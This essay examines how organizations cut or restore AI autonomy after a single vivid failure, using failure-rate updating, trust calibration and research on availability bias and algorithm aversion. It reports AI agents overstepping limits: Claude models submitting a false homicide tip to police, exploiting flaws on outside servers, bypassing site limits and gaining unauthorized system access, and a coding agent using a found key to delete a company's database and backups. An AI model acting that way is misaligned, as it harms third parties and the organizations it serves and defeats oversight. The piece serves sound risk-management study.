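# How Single Salient AI Failures Change the Autonomy Organizations Give to AI

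## What delegated autonomy is, and what it means to correct too much or too little

Delegated autonomy is what an AI system may do without a human deciding or approving each step. A company that lets an AI system answer customers' emails, change program code or browse the web has delegated some autonomy to it, and can take some of it back. Organizations often do this after a single failure that many people hear about. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, turned off live internet access for all of its internal evaluations (the tests it runs on its own models) after finding that Claude models had taken several unintended actions online. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the one that made the news, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a police web form with an invented tip about an unsolved killing.

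Whether a cut like this goes too far or not far enough depends on what the organization changed and how much anyone could learn from the failure.

### The settings an organization can change

An organization that gives an AI system autonomy controls several things separately: which tasks it hands over, which systems and data the AI can reach, which actions need approval, how fast and at what scale the AI acts, and who monitors it.

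The settings users think about most readily are which tasks to give an AI and whether it needs approval. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students five everyday jobs to do with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, send emails and run commands as well as answer questions. After each job, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5. Their trust averaged 3.95 when it compared internship offers and 3.10 when it wrote and sent an email to a professor. They also rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first, which averaged 4.65 for the email but only 2.40 for checking which file to hand in as a final assignment, the task the researchers had classed as having the highest stakes.

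So high stakes alone did not make the students want an approval step. The email went to another person and could not be unsent, whereas the student still made the final decision after the file check. All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them, although most thought the email was adequate. The researchers use the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user accepts the work but regrets that the agent acted without permission. They caution that the two tasks differ in several ways, so they cannot separate the effect of irreversibility from the effect of an outsider seeing the result. They suggest setting approval by type of action. For example, an agent might always ask before it sends an email, never ask before it searches files, and ask once before it writes to them.

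Reach is separate from approval and covers the files, accounts, networks and access keys that an AI system can use at all. Anthropic's October measure limited reach by letting the evaluations continue only without the live web. Reach is easy to get wrong because an agent can use any password or key it finds, including ones nobody meant it to have.

Speed and scale determine how much harm an error can do before anyone steps in. They include how many copies of a system run at once, how long each may run and how much it may spend. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 reports of an agent handling a task in a way its user did not expect. The most common complaint, at 15.4 percent, was an agent that kept running without making progress. One user they surveyed now sets explicit limits on time and the number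 of attempts.

Monitoring an AI system doesn't reduce what it is permitted to do, but it affects how long a mistake lasts. A monitor that can stop an action as it happens gives much more protection than a reviewer who reads a sample of logs a month later. The false tip in Philadelphia was dated July 18, and the city's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

These settings can partly substitute for one another. An organization that trusts its monitoring may be able to leave an agent with wide reach, while one without monitoring may need to require approval for almost everything the agent does. This makes it hard to tell from one changed rule how much autonomy a system has lost.

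### Salience, severity and weight as evidence

A salient failure is one that draws attention out of proportion to its weight as evidence, because it is vivid, recent or widely reported. The Philadelphia tip was all three, with a homicide, a police department and a made-up witness in a story that takes one sentence to tell. Two headlines from the following days led with it: ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) and Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Yet Anthropic's disclosure also covered models that exploited software flaws on outside servers, which most security engineers would probably find more worrying. What stands out depends partly on the audience. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), written for a trade site about search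 engines, led with models that worked around website restrictions.

Severity is the harm a failure caused or could have caused. The harm here was slight because a spam filter caught the tip and no detective acted on it.

Weight as evidence is a separate matter. It is how much the failure should change an estimate of how often a system will fail, and in what way. The spam filter doesn't affect that weight, because the model behaved exactly as it would have if the tip had reached a detective and sent the police after an innocent person. The incident was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It exposed a specific gap in the model's instructions, which barred it from logging in, entering personal data or buying anything, but did not rule out submitting forms. An organization could learn a good deal from that gap without any harm having occurred, yet learn very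 little from a terrible accident whose cause it already knew and had included in its estimate.

The opposite mismatch, a serious failure that draws no attention, is harder to study because people cannot report what they never noticed. Mittal and colleagues studied this indirectly by asking 73 experienced users of AI agents to read short scenarios and rate how serious each kind of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across 23 kinds of failure, those rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). For example, users gave one of the highest severity ratings, 4.24 out of 5, to an agent that bypasses a security control to finish its task, and they expected to have trouble noticing it. These ratings are opinions about scenarios, not measurements of harm, but they give some reason to doubt that the failures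 people talk about are the ones that matter most.

The same survey shows that memory is a poor measure of how common different AI failures are. Before reading any scenarios, the participants tried to recall a failure of their own, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific one. How often they recalled a kind of failure was unrelated to how many of them had experienced it. For example, nobody mentioned excessive flattery unprompted, though 13 of the 16 participants who rated it had experienced it. Counts of Reddit posts were no better a measure, and the researchers note that people may post mostly about what is unusual, frustrating or consequential. An organization that reacts to the failures it hears about therefore relies on a skewed sample.

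Hearing about a failure may also affect which setting people want to change. Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose taking away the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned more towards rewriting its instructions or checking its work by hand.

### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

The idea that people can rely on a machine too little as well as too much predates current AI. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave researchers terms for it. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, in which the operator stops checking or lets the machine's output bias a decision. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped.

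*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives an example of each kind of error. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

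Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. Suppose a dangerous condition is present in one case in 1,000. An alarm that never misses it, but also goes off in 1 percent of the safe cases, will produce about ten false alarms for every true one. Operators who face that ratio soon start to ignore the alarm or turn it off, even though it catches every real danger. Parasuraman and Riley add a fourth term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a job without enough thought for the people who must work alongside the machine. Abuse can lead operators into misuse or disuse.

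Most of this vocabulary describes individual operators, but an organization can also produce disuse by withdrawing an AI system from staff who trust it and use it well. Whether withdrawing a system is disuse, or keeping it is misuse, depends on how it compares with the alternative. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces both errors partly to people misjudging how useful the automated option or the manual one is. Suppose an AI system gets 2 percent of insurance claims wrong, and its errors cost about as much as human ones. Withdrawing it is disuse if the staff who replace it would get 4 percent wrong, but keeping it is misuse if they would get 1 percent wrong.

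Lee and See connected these errors to trust. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, since an operator may trust a system and still have no time to set it up. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. Kraus et al. (2019) likewise say that neither occurs when trust is calibrated.

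But a correct overall level of trust is not enough. Lee and See add "resolution", which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large improvement in a system increases people's trust only slightly. They also add "specificity", which can be functional or temporal. Functional specificity means trust attaches to particular functions rather than to the whole system. Someone with this kind of trust could read about the police tip, stop letting the model submit web forms, and still use it to summarize documents. Temporal specificity means trust changes as the system or its circumstances change, for instance after a repair. Both kinds of specificity matter after an incident, when people may be tempted to form one lasting opinion of "the AI".

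### Over-correction, under-correction and the wrong target

An organization over-corrects when it cuts an AI's autonomy by more, more broadly or for longer than the evidence from the incident supports, and under-corrects when its response is smaller, narrower or shorter than that evidence supports. The same response can be too broad but too short, so it helps to look at size, breadth and duration separately.

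| Dimension | What it measures | Too much | Too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How far the organization turns each setting | It bans an action that an approval step would make safe | It rewords an instruction when the agent should lose the permission |
| Breadth | Which systems, tasks and teams the change covers | It restricts systems that do not share the fault | It repairs one system and leaves the same fault in others |
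| Duration | How long the change lasts | It keeps the limit after it has fixed the fault | It lifts the limit before anyone has tested the repair |

Anthropic's response to earlier incidents shows how the dimensions vary. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own such tests, and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (tasks on which a model trains by trial and error) for several weeks. By the end of August it had restarted the tests and most of the training under new conditions, while some high-risk environments stayed off. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that neither Anthropic nor its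 rival OpenAI was stopping development altogether. The pauses fully stopped the activities they covered, but they covered a limited part of the company's work and most were short. The October measure, by contrast, covers every internal evaluation but removes only live internet access, and it lasts until Anthropic has confirmed that its monitoring works.

Whether either shape is an over-correction depends on how far the incident should change an estimate of risk, which takes some calculation, and on when one makes the judgement. On the first day, an organization may not know whether the fault lies in one configuration file or in every model it runs, so a broad pause can be reasonable. The same pause becomes an over-correction if it stays as broad after investigators have traced the fault to the configuration file.

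A response can also be sensible in size, breadth and duration and still fail because it addresses the wrong cause. Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in March 2026. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes one that blocked checkout and account access for six hours. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Amazon had linked a run of incidents to AI-assisted changes and now required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code. Amazon disputes this. It told Fortune (2026) that it has no such rule, that only one incident involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

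If Amazon's account of the cause is right, the reported rule would have been a poor fit for the problem. A senior engineer might have caught the bad advice, but the outdated page would still have been there for the next agent or engineer to read. If the early internal document was right and AI-assisted changes caused a series of incidents, the rule makes much more sense. Outsiders cannot yet tell which account is right, which is common after an incident.

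A single response can be both too broad and too shallow. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that provides software for car rental firms. An AI coding agent ran into a mismatch in its login details during a routine task. It searched for an access key, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's main database and the backups. If a company in this position banned all AI tools but left the key where it was, staff could no longer use AI to draft letters or translate documents, which had no part in the accident. A faulty script, a careless contractor or an intruder could still find the key and delete everything again. Cancelling the key, storing the backups out of its reach and requiring a person to confirm any deletion would remove far more of the danger and take away far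 less autonomy.

Mistakes of this kind have effects beyond the original decision. After an incident, the organization sets new limits based on how people judge what happened. Other organizations and regulators that hear about it may set limits of their own. Some of these limits remain after the problem is solved, and others lapse before then. While the limits are in force, the AI does less work, so there is less data on how it behaves. When more capable systems arrive, organizations have to decide how far to trust them based on whatever record the earlier limits allowed them to build.

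## How much one incident should change an estimate of risk

Whether an organization over-corrects after an AI failure depends on how far the failure should have changed its estimate of the risk. Engineers face the same question with machines that rarely break. They divide the number of failures by the amount of use, and update this rate when a new failure occurs. How much one more failure changes the rate depends mostly on how many have already been recorded.

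### Adding one failure to the record

Suppose a company's AI agent pays suppliers' invoices, and a failure means sending money to the wrong account. If the company has recorded *a* failures in *b* payments, it estimates the failure rate as *a*/*b*. If the agent is new, the company has no record, so it assumes values for *a* and *b*, perhaps from its experience with an earlier model. If the agent then makes *t* more payments and fails *y* times, the estimate becomes (*a* + *y*)/(*b* + *t*).

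This is the gamma-Poisson update. It models the number of failures with a Poisson distribution, which suits rare events that occur independently and at a steady rate. A gamma distribution represents the company's uncertainty about that rate. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, apply the update to nuclear reactors, counting accidents and years of reactor operation. They point out that *b* measures confidence, so the larger it is, the more new evidence it takes to move the estimate. The US National Academies give the same formula for equipment tests, where *b* counts miles.

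One new failure adds 1 to *a* and hardly changes *b*, so the estimate rises from *a*/*b* to about (*a* + 1)/*b*. The example below applies this to two companies whose agents start with the same estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

| | Company with a short record | Company with a long record |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 1 failure in 10,000 payments | 20 failures in 200,000 payments |
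| After the incident | 2 in 10,000 | 21 in 200,000 |
| Rise in the estimate | 100% | 5% |

The rise is always about 1/*a*, so the same incident doubles one company's estimate and barely moves the other's.

Successful payments also change the estimate. If the company with the short record had processed another 10,000 payments before its second failure, its estimate would still be 1 in 10,000 (2 in 20,000). The estimate would have fallen slowly with each successful payment, then returned to that level after the failure. A failure that occurs roughly when expected from the agent's record is not evidence that the agent has become more dangerous.

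*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), a paper on inductive reasoning, covers a case that helps to justify assuming one failure for an agent that has never failed. Someone who starts out treating every possible success rate as equally likely, and then sees *n* successes in a row, should put the chance that the next attempt fails at 1/(*n* + 2). If one of the *n* attempts failed, the chance is 2/(*n* + 2). A first failure in 9,998 attempts therefore raises the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The change is much larger for someone who believed that the agent could never fail, because they have to give up that belief entirely.

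Expert opinion can also limit how much one incident changes an estimate. In an exercise from NTNU, a Norwegian university, engineers expect a detector to fail 0.7 times per million hours, with a standard deviation of 0.3. They then observe one failure in 525,600 hours, a rate of 1.9 per million on its own. The updated estimate is only about 0.78 per million, because the engineers' initial estimate carries as much weight as observing 5.4 failures in 7.8 million hours.

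### From a failure rate to a decision

After a company raises its estimate of risk, delegating a task to AI still makes sense if the failure rate multiplied by the loss per failure is below the benefit per task. The benefit is what the company gains compared with the next best way of doing the work, such as paying a clerk.

Suppose the invoice agent saves $5 per payment and a failure costs $20,000. The highest failure rate a company can accept is then 5/20,000, or 1 in 4,000. At the original rate of 1 in 10,000, it should expect to lose $2 per payment, and at the doubled rate, $4. Both are less than $5, so even the company with the short record should keep using the agent. But another failure soon afterwards would raise that company's estimate to 3 in 10,000 and its expected loss to $6 per payment, and it should then stop.

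Now suppose the company learns from the incident that a failure can cost $100,000. The highest acceptable failure rate falls to 1 in 20,000. At the original rate of 1 in 10,000, the company was already losing an average of $10 per payment to save $5, so delegation was unjustified even before the failure. The company should respond strongly because it underestimated the loss, not because the failure rate has risen.

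The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* makes a similar argument about pandemics, using invented numbers. In its example, someone thinks it equally likely that laboratory leaks cause a pandemic in 33 percent of decades or in 10 percent. If one pandemic turns out to be a leak, the odds shift to 76–24 in favor of the higher rate, and the estimated chance of another in the next decade rises from about 21 percent to 27.5 percent. The post argues that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5 percent should probably want to ban it at 20 percent too.

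A company that learns a failure could cost more than it had assumed can also reduce the possible loss instead of withdrawing the agent. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) treats the chance that a failure causes harm as dependent on the level of automation. Its example is Knight Capital, whose automated trading system malfunctioned in 2012 and did damage faster than staff could intervene. If the invoice company caps payments so that no failure can cost more than $20,000, the limit returns to 1 in 4,000 and the agent can keep running.

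### Failures of an unknown type

The calculation so far assumes that the new failure belongs to a type already in the record. If the invoice agent starts changing suppliers' bank details without being asked, the company can't use its count of misdirected payments to estimate how often that will happen, or to predict what else the agent might do that nobody has listed.

The Good-Turing estimator, which dates from 1953, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 1,000 sessions with an agent have produced 30 types of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next session will produce a new type of failure is roughly 3 percent.

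Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, extend the idea to developers who check results as they go and stop testing once satisfied. They tried their method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of a new type of failure in the next session was below 10 percent. Their 538 types are very fine distinctions, and a company that grouped failures more broadly would need fewer sessions.

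Each discovery of a new type of failure leaves fewer to find, as Li and colleagues prove, but it can also show that the organization had underestimated how many there were. An organization that finds a new type after a few hundred sessions should probably expect others, and it has good reason to limit what the agent can access while it looks for them.

### Faults that every copy shares

When a clerk pays a forged invoice, the likely causes include tiredness, poor training and dishonesty. Other clerks have different habits and experience, so the error changes the estimate of their risk only a little, unless they all follow the same bad procedure. A hundred copies of an AI agent share the same underlying model and often the same instructions and tools, so if a forged invoice with a certain layout gets past one copy, it will probably get past the others.

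*Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) formalizes a related idea for networks of agents. When one agent fails, the estimated risk for another changes according to their covariance, a measure of how strongly the two vary together. If they don't vary together, one agent's failure gives no information about the other. Human colleagues usually vary together to some degree, and copies of one model doing the same job do so almost completely.

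Experiments suggest that people generalize more readily from one AI's failure than from one person's. They have some reason to, because copies of an AI share faults. But one copy's successes are also evidence about the others. If a hundred copies have made 200,000 payments between them, the company can treat those payments as one record, and a single ordinary failure raises the estimated risk for all of them by only 5 percent.

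A shared fault also makes failures more likely to happen close together. A hundred clerks who each make one mistake in 10,000 payments will rarely make them all on the same day, while a new forgery could get past a hundred copies of an agent within an hour. Even if both companies average the same number of failures over several years, the one using agents must be able to survive losing $2 million at once, and it has a much stronger reason to act quickly after the first loss. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends modelling these correlated failures explicitly, and warns that experts may overestimate the likelihood of a recent, high-profile failure compared with less noticeable but more common ones.

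Copies of a language model don't always behave alike, because each chooses its words partly at random. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) examines cases where this randomness causes a model to fail on a prompt it usually handles safely. If investigators can recreate the situation just before an incident, they can run the agent through it a thousand times, which they couldn't do with a human clerk. If the agent fails in 600 of those runs, every copy that meets the same situation is dangerous. If it never fails again, the incident was probably due to chance and should be counted as one ordinary failure.

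### Learning from one case

Investigators can usually learn much more from an incident than they would by counting it as a single data point. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) describe two strategies for learning from very few events. Organizations can experience each event more richly, and they can simulate experiences they have not had.

In *Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly*, Beck and Plowman (2009) explain that experiencing an event richly means asking questions while it is still unfolding, instead of waiting for its consequences. It also means collecting interpretations from different parts of the organization and letting people disagree about which outcomes matter. Flight Safety Foundation (2022) similarly advises airlines to treat a unique event as a detailed story, because they have so few accidents that they would otherwise learn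 very little from them.

The false police tip in Philadelphia counts as only one failure, but its details provide at least two separate findings. The gap in the model's instructions could affect every model that received them, whatever the failure rate. The two-month delay is evidence about monitoring, which matters for many failures unrelated to police forms.

Simulating experience means working through what could have happened, such as a detective acting on the false tip. This gives a better estimate of the loss than counting only actual harm, which would put it close to zero. Organizations often fail to do this. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* reports that information about near misses led people to choose riskier options, although they did not necessarily think failure was less likely. They seem to have felt safer without a reason to.

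Learning so much from one event is dangerous because the next event may seem to support the opposite lesson. Astral Codex Ten gives an example from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had close ties to the movement, people told its members to challenge deceptive chief executives early and insist on strong boards. After OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, people told them to wait for firm proof and beware of strong boards. Each lesson fit the case it came from, but neither works as a general rule.

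This is why March and colleagues assess such learning for validity as well as reliability. Everyone in an organization may agree on what an incident means and still be wrong. After an AI failure, rerunning the agent and checking its logs can settle some disagreements about the cause. A detailed account of the incident is most useful for finding out what went wrong and how bad it could have been, and much less useful for estimating how often such failures will happen.

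### Rare catastrophes and changing systems

One objection is that nobody can estimate a rate for a catastrophe that has happened once or never, or for a system that changes every few months. The second problem is real because, as Li and colleagues note, past observations provide no information about future ones if a failure rate can change arbitrarily from one observation to the next. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends retesting AI systems after their models, data or tools change. It does not calculate failure rates from incident reports that omit exposure, the amount of use over which the failures occurred.

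The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 raised estimates of the risk of a meltdown by very different amounts, depending on how they treated old evidence. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque counted ten accidents since the 1950s in which a reactor core at least partly melted, and compared four ways of estimating the rate of such accidents. Fukushima raised the estimate by 8 percent when they gave all past years equal weight, and more than tripled it when they allowed for a steady improvement in safety. Their preferred model reduces the weight of old evidence by about 19 percent a year, leaving about an eighth after ten years. With that model, the accident multiplied the estimate by 44, although the paper's abstract gives a factor of ten. A later version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (2014), also found a larger increase than the simpler models did.

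They defend the large increase partly because the accident revealed weaknesses that other plants probably share, such as underestimated natural hazards and regulators too close to the industry. A reader who thinks those weaknesses were specific to Japan should prefer a smaller increase. Readers can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same record, depending on how much of it they think still applies.

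Companies can discount their AI records in the same way. Suppose the company with 20 failures in 200,000 payments has just replaced the model behind its agent and gives the old record only 5 percent of its former weight. It now has the equivalent of 1 failure in 10,000 payments. One new failure would double its estimate, as it did for the company with the short record.

A handful of accidents can refute an optimistic estimate of how often a rare catastrophe occurs. An industry study put the rate of core damage in US reactors at about one accident in 50,000 reactor-years. By 2011, the world had seen ten such accidents in roughly 14,500 reactor-years. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, concluded that this record was enough to rule out the industry's predictions with very high confidence. Confirming a very low rate is much harder because it takes an enormous amount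 of use without failures.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses importance sampling to estimate the rates of some AI failures that are too rare to observe directly. Researchers alter a model until it fails often, count the failures, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Even a rate of one in a billion matters if a billion people run agents continuously. But researchers must first specify which failure they are looking for, so the method can't estimate the rate of a type nobody has imagined.

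Someone might reply that an organization should take precautions instead of relying on a best estimate when the rate is so uncertain and the loss could be ruinous. It could, for example, require 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below the limit of 1 in 4,000. After its second failure, the company with the short record cannot meet that standard, because its true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 2,100. The company with the long record can, because its rate is unlikely to exceed 1 in 6,900.

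However, the company with the short record could not have met the standard before the incident either, because its rate could plausibly have been 1 in 3,300 then. If it wanted that much caution, it should have required a person to approve payments from the beginning. Precaution is a good reason to keep agents away from actions that could ruin an organization, such as deleting its backups, but it applies as much before an incident as after one. It also has to apply to people doing the same work, since they sometimes delete backups too.

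### Why a temporary stop can be right

Suppose the invoice agent fails the morning after an update, and the company can't yet tell whether the failure was bad luck or the result of a shared fault. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the update introduced a fault affecting 1 payment in 100. Otherwise, it expects a failure rate of 2 in 10,000. Weighting the two possibilities gives an expected rate of about 1 in 850. At $20,000 per failure, the expected loss is $23.60 per payment, far more than the $5 the agent saves.

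If the agent makes 1,000 payments a day and the investigation takes three days, stopping it costs the company $15,000 in lost savings and avoids about $71,000 in expected losses. If the investigators then rule out a fault, the expected loss returns to $4 per payment, less than the $5 the agent saves, and the company should switch it back on. With these figures, even about a 0.5% chance of a fault is enough to justify a stop, as long as stopping and restarting are cheap.

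The suspected fault has to be plausible. A fault that affects 1 payment in 100 would already have caused about 2,000 failures in 200,000 payments, so a company with 21 failures can dismiss that possibility unless something has recently changed. A recent update, a new supplier system or a new type of fraud is a much better reason to stop than the amount of publicity. If investigators can't find the cause, the company can restart most of the work and require approval for payments similar to the one that failed.

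Incidents may also cluster, in which case the risk really is higher for a while after each one. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, suggest that this could happen with AI agents because an agent that makes a false claim may rely on it in later steps. In their model, each incident raises the expected rate of further incidents, and the effect fades with time. On 78 coding sessions containing 52 errors, it predicted errors better than a model that left out previous incidents. A second dataset, with 9,017 decisions by AI agents, gave a similar result.

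Yan and colleagues then trained a simulated supervisor to decide when a human should take over. In one example, the supervisor became more likely to take control after incidents and to hand it back as their effect faded. How long the human stayed in charge depended heavily on how much incidents were assumed to affect later risk. In runs that began with the AI in control, humans were in charge 0.9 percent of the time when incidents had half the usual effect, and 73.6 percent when they had one and a half times that effect. The error data came from individual coding sessions and the supervision results from a simulation, so they support returning control after a quiet period but can't show how many days or weeks a company should wait.

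## How a vivid failure changes the judgement of the people who delegate

To calculate how much an incident should change its estimate of risk, an organization needs to know how many failures and how many tasks there have been. A manager who has just read about an AI agent deleting a company's database usually knows neither, so they judge the risk in other ways, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. The findings help explain why people often want to take back more autonomy from AI than the evidence supports, and sometimes take back too little.

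### How easily an example comes to mind

In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. They called this the availability heuristic. It often works, because common events are usually easier to remember than rare ones. Someone who wants to know how risky driving is can get a rough answer by counting the friends who have had accidents.

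But ease of recall also depends on how recent, close and shocking an event was. Tversky and Kahneman noted that a traffic accident seems more likely for a while after one has seen an overturned car by the road, although the road is as safe as it was the day before. Similarly, when an AI agent has made 200,000 correct payments and sent one to the wrong account, nobody remembers any particular correct payment, so the error may be the only example that comes to mind.

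The heuristic can also make people underestimate a risk. *Do managers overreact to salient risks?* (Dessaint and Matray, 2017) describes surveys of homeowners in areas prone to floods and earthquakes. Most ignored the danger and bought no insurance, but after a disaster drew their attention to it, uninsured homeowners were willing to pay ten times the normal price. People can therefore take too little precaution against a risk for years and then overreact within a week, even though the risk hasn't changed.

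Managers might judge better because they have advisers, committees and money at stake. Dessaint and Matray tested this with 15 hurricanes that struck the US mainland between 1989 and 2008, each of which did more than $5 billion of damage. For every county a hurricane hit, they took the five nearest counties that had escaped and compared companies headquartered there with companies farther away. They measured how much cash the companies held, because companies keep cash partly to protect themselves against sudden losses.

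A nearby hurricane is frightening, but it doesn't make another one more likely. The number of hurricanes reaching the US mainland has shown no trend since 1850, and Dessaint and Matray found that a strike did not help to predict later ones. Yet after a hurricane, companies near the disaster area raised their cash holdings by 1.1 percentage points of total assets relative to companies farther away, or about $15 million each. These companies had only about a 6 percent chance of being hit, and a hit reduced a company's market value by about $14 million on average, so their expected loss was less than $1 million.

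A reserve has to be about as large as the loss to be much use, so the amount alone doesn't prove that the managers made a mistake. The timing is stronger evidence, because they built up the extra cash in the year after the hurricane and let it fall back to its old level over the following year. If they had discovered a real danger, they should have kept the money for much longer. They also reacted to the first and second hurricanes nearby but barely to later ones.

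The extra cash earned less than the safest investments would have paid, and investors valued each dollar of it less. Damage to the regional economy seems unlikely to explain the increase in cash, because Dessaint and Matray found a similar increase among US companies in earthquake zones after violent earthquakes abroad, which could hardly have disrupted business at home.

AI failures differ from hurricanes in that two companies often run the same model, so a failure at one can reveal a fault at the other. Some extra caution after another company's incident is therefore reasonable, though the hurricane study can't show how much. The study does give good reason to doubt that professional experience and a financial stake are enough to prevent an overreaction.

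### Losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person

Availability affects how people judge both human and AI failures. Algorithm aversion, which is specific to machines, means abandoning an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performs better than the human alternative.

The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with about 2,400 participants. In the first, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read real applicants' test scores, work experience and other details, and predicted how well each applicant had gone on to do compared with classmates. A statistical model also predicted each applicant's performance from the same information.

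The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw how accurate they were, another saw how accurate the model's were, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's for the next ten applicants. The model was the better choice in every group, because people's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the experiments that used this task.

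Two other experiments used an easier comparison, in which participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. People made nearly twice as much error as the model on this task. *Reproducing the original findings*, a later reanalysis of data from the larger experiment, gives the number of people in each group who chose the model.

| What participants saw before choosing | Chose the model | Share |
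|---|---|---|
| Neither set of predictions | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Their own predictions | 157 of 261 | 60% |
| The model's predictions | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

Seeing the model make predictions reduced the share of people who chose it from 57 percent to 43 percent overall. People who saw both the model's predictions and their own were the least likely to choose the model, although most had just seen it outperform them (83 percent across all five experiments).

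Participants judged themselves less strictly than they judged the model. In the admissions experiment, they rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 if they had seen no predictions, and at 2.49 if they had seen the model's. Their confidence in their own predictions fell only from 2.70 to 2.47 after they had seen their own, a difference that could be due to chance, even though their mistakes were larger than the model's. Seeing the model err also made participants less likely to choose it over a stranger's predictions.

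One possible reason is that people think humans are better than algorithms at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did. Someone who believes this can expect a colleague to learn from an error but see an algorithm's error as a permanent defect. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* links a similar belief to people's readiness to blame other AI systems for one system's error. Dietvorst and colleagues found little support for another explanation, that people want perfect predictions and believe only a human can provide them, because participants in every group thought the model was more likely than a person to get an answer exactly right.

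Participants in the airline experiment were right to lose some confidence in the model. Those who had seen none of its predictions expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen ten expected about 15. The true figure was 6, so seeing the errors had made their expectations more realistic. Their mistake was to go back to human predictions, which got only about 2 states exactly right. An organization can make the same mistake if it learns from an incident that its AI system is worse than it believed, then hands the work to staff without checking how often they fail.

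These experiments are limited evidence about AI agents. The algorithms were statistical formulas that made predictions, and participants saw a series of ordinary errors rather than one disaster. More than four in ten still chose the algorithm after seeing it err. Dietvorst and colleagues also say they don't know whether the effect would hold if an algorithm were many times more accurate than a person, as some AI systems now are on some tasks.

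Earlier research on automation found a similar loss of trust. Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2003 that people initially trusted an automated aid but came to distrust even a reliable one after watching it make errors. Explaining why the aid might err restored some of their trust and made them rely on it more, even when the aid didn't deserve their trust. A convincing explanation of an AI incident may therefore reassure managers too much, especially if the organization hasn't tested whether it is true.

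### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) showed that people do not distrust algorithms in general, as many later writers had concluded from the 2015 experiments. Participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then change their answer. Everyone in an experiment received the same advice, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

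They measured how far each person moved towards the advice. Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 pounds, and revises the guess to 153. That person has moved halfway, for a score of 50 percent. In this task, people moved 45 percent of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 30 percent towards the same advice from other people. The gap was about as large when people predicted how songs would rank in the charts (37 percent against 21 percent), and it remained when they predicted whether two strangers would be attracted to each other (38 percent against 26 percent).

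Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, most recruited through a society for the study of decision making, to guess the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice, so even specialists believed in a general aversion that the participants didn't show.

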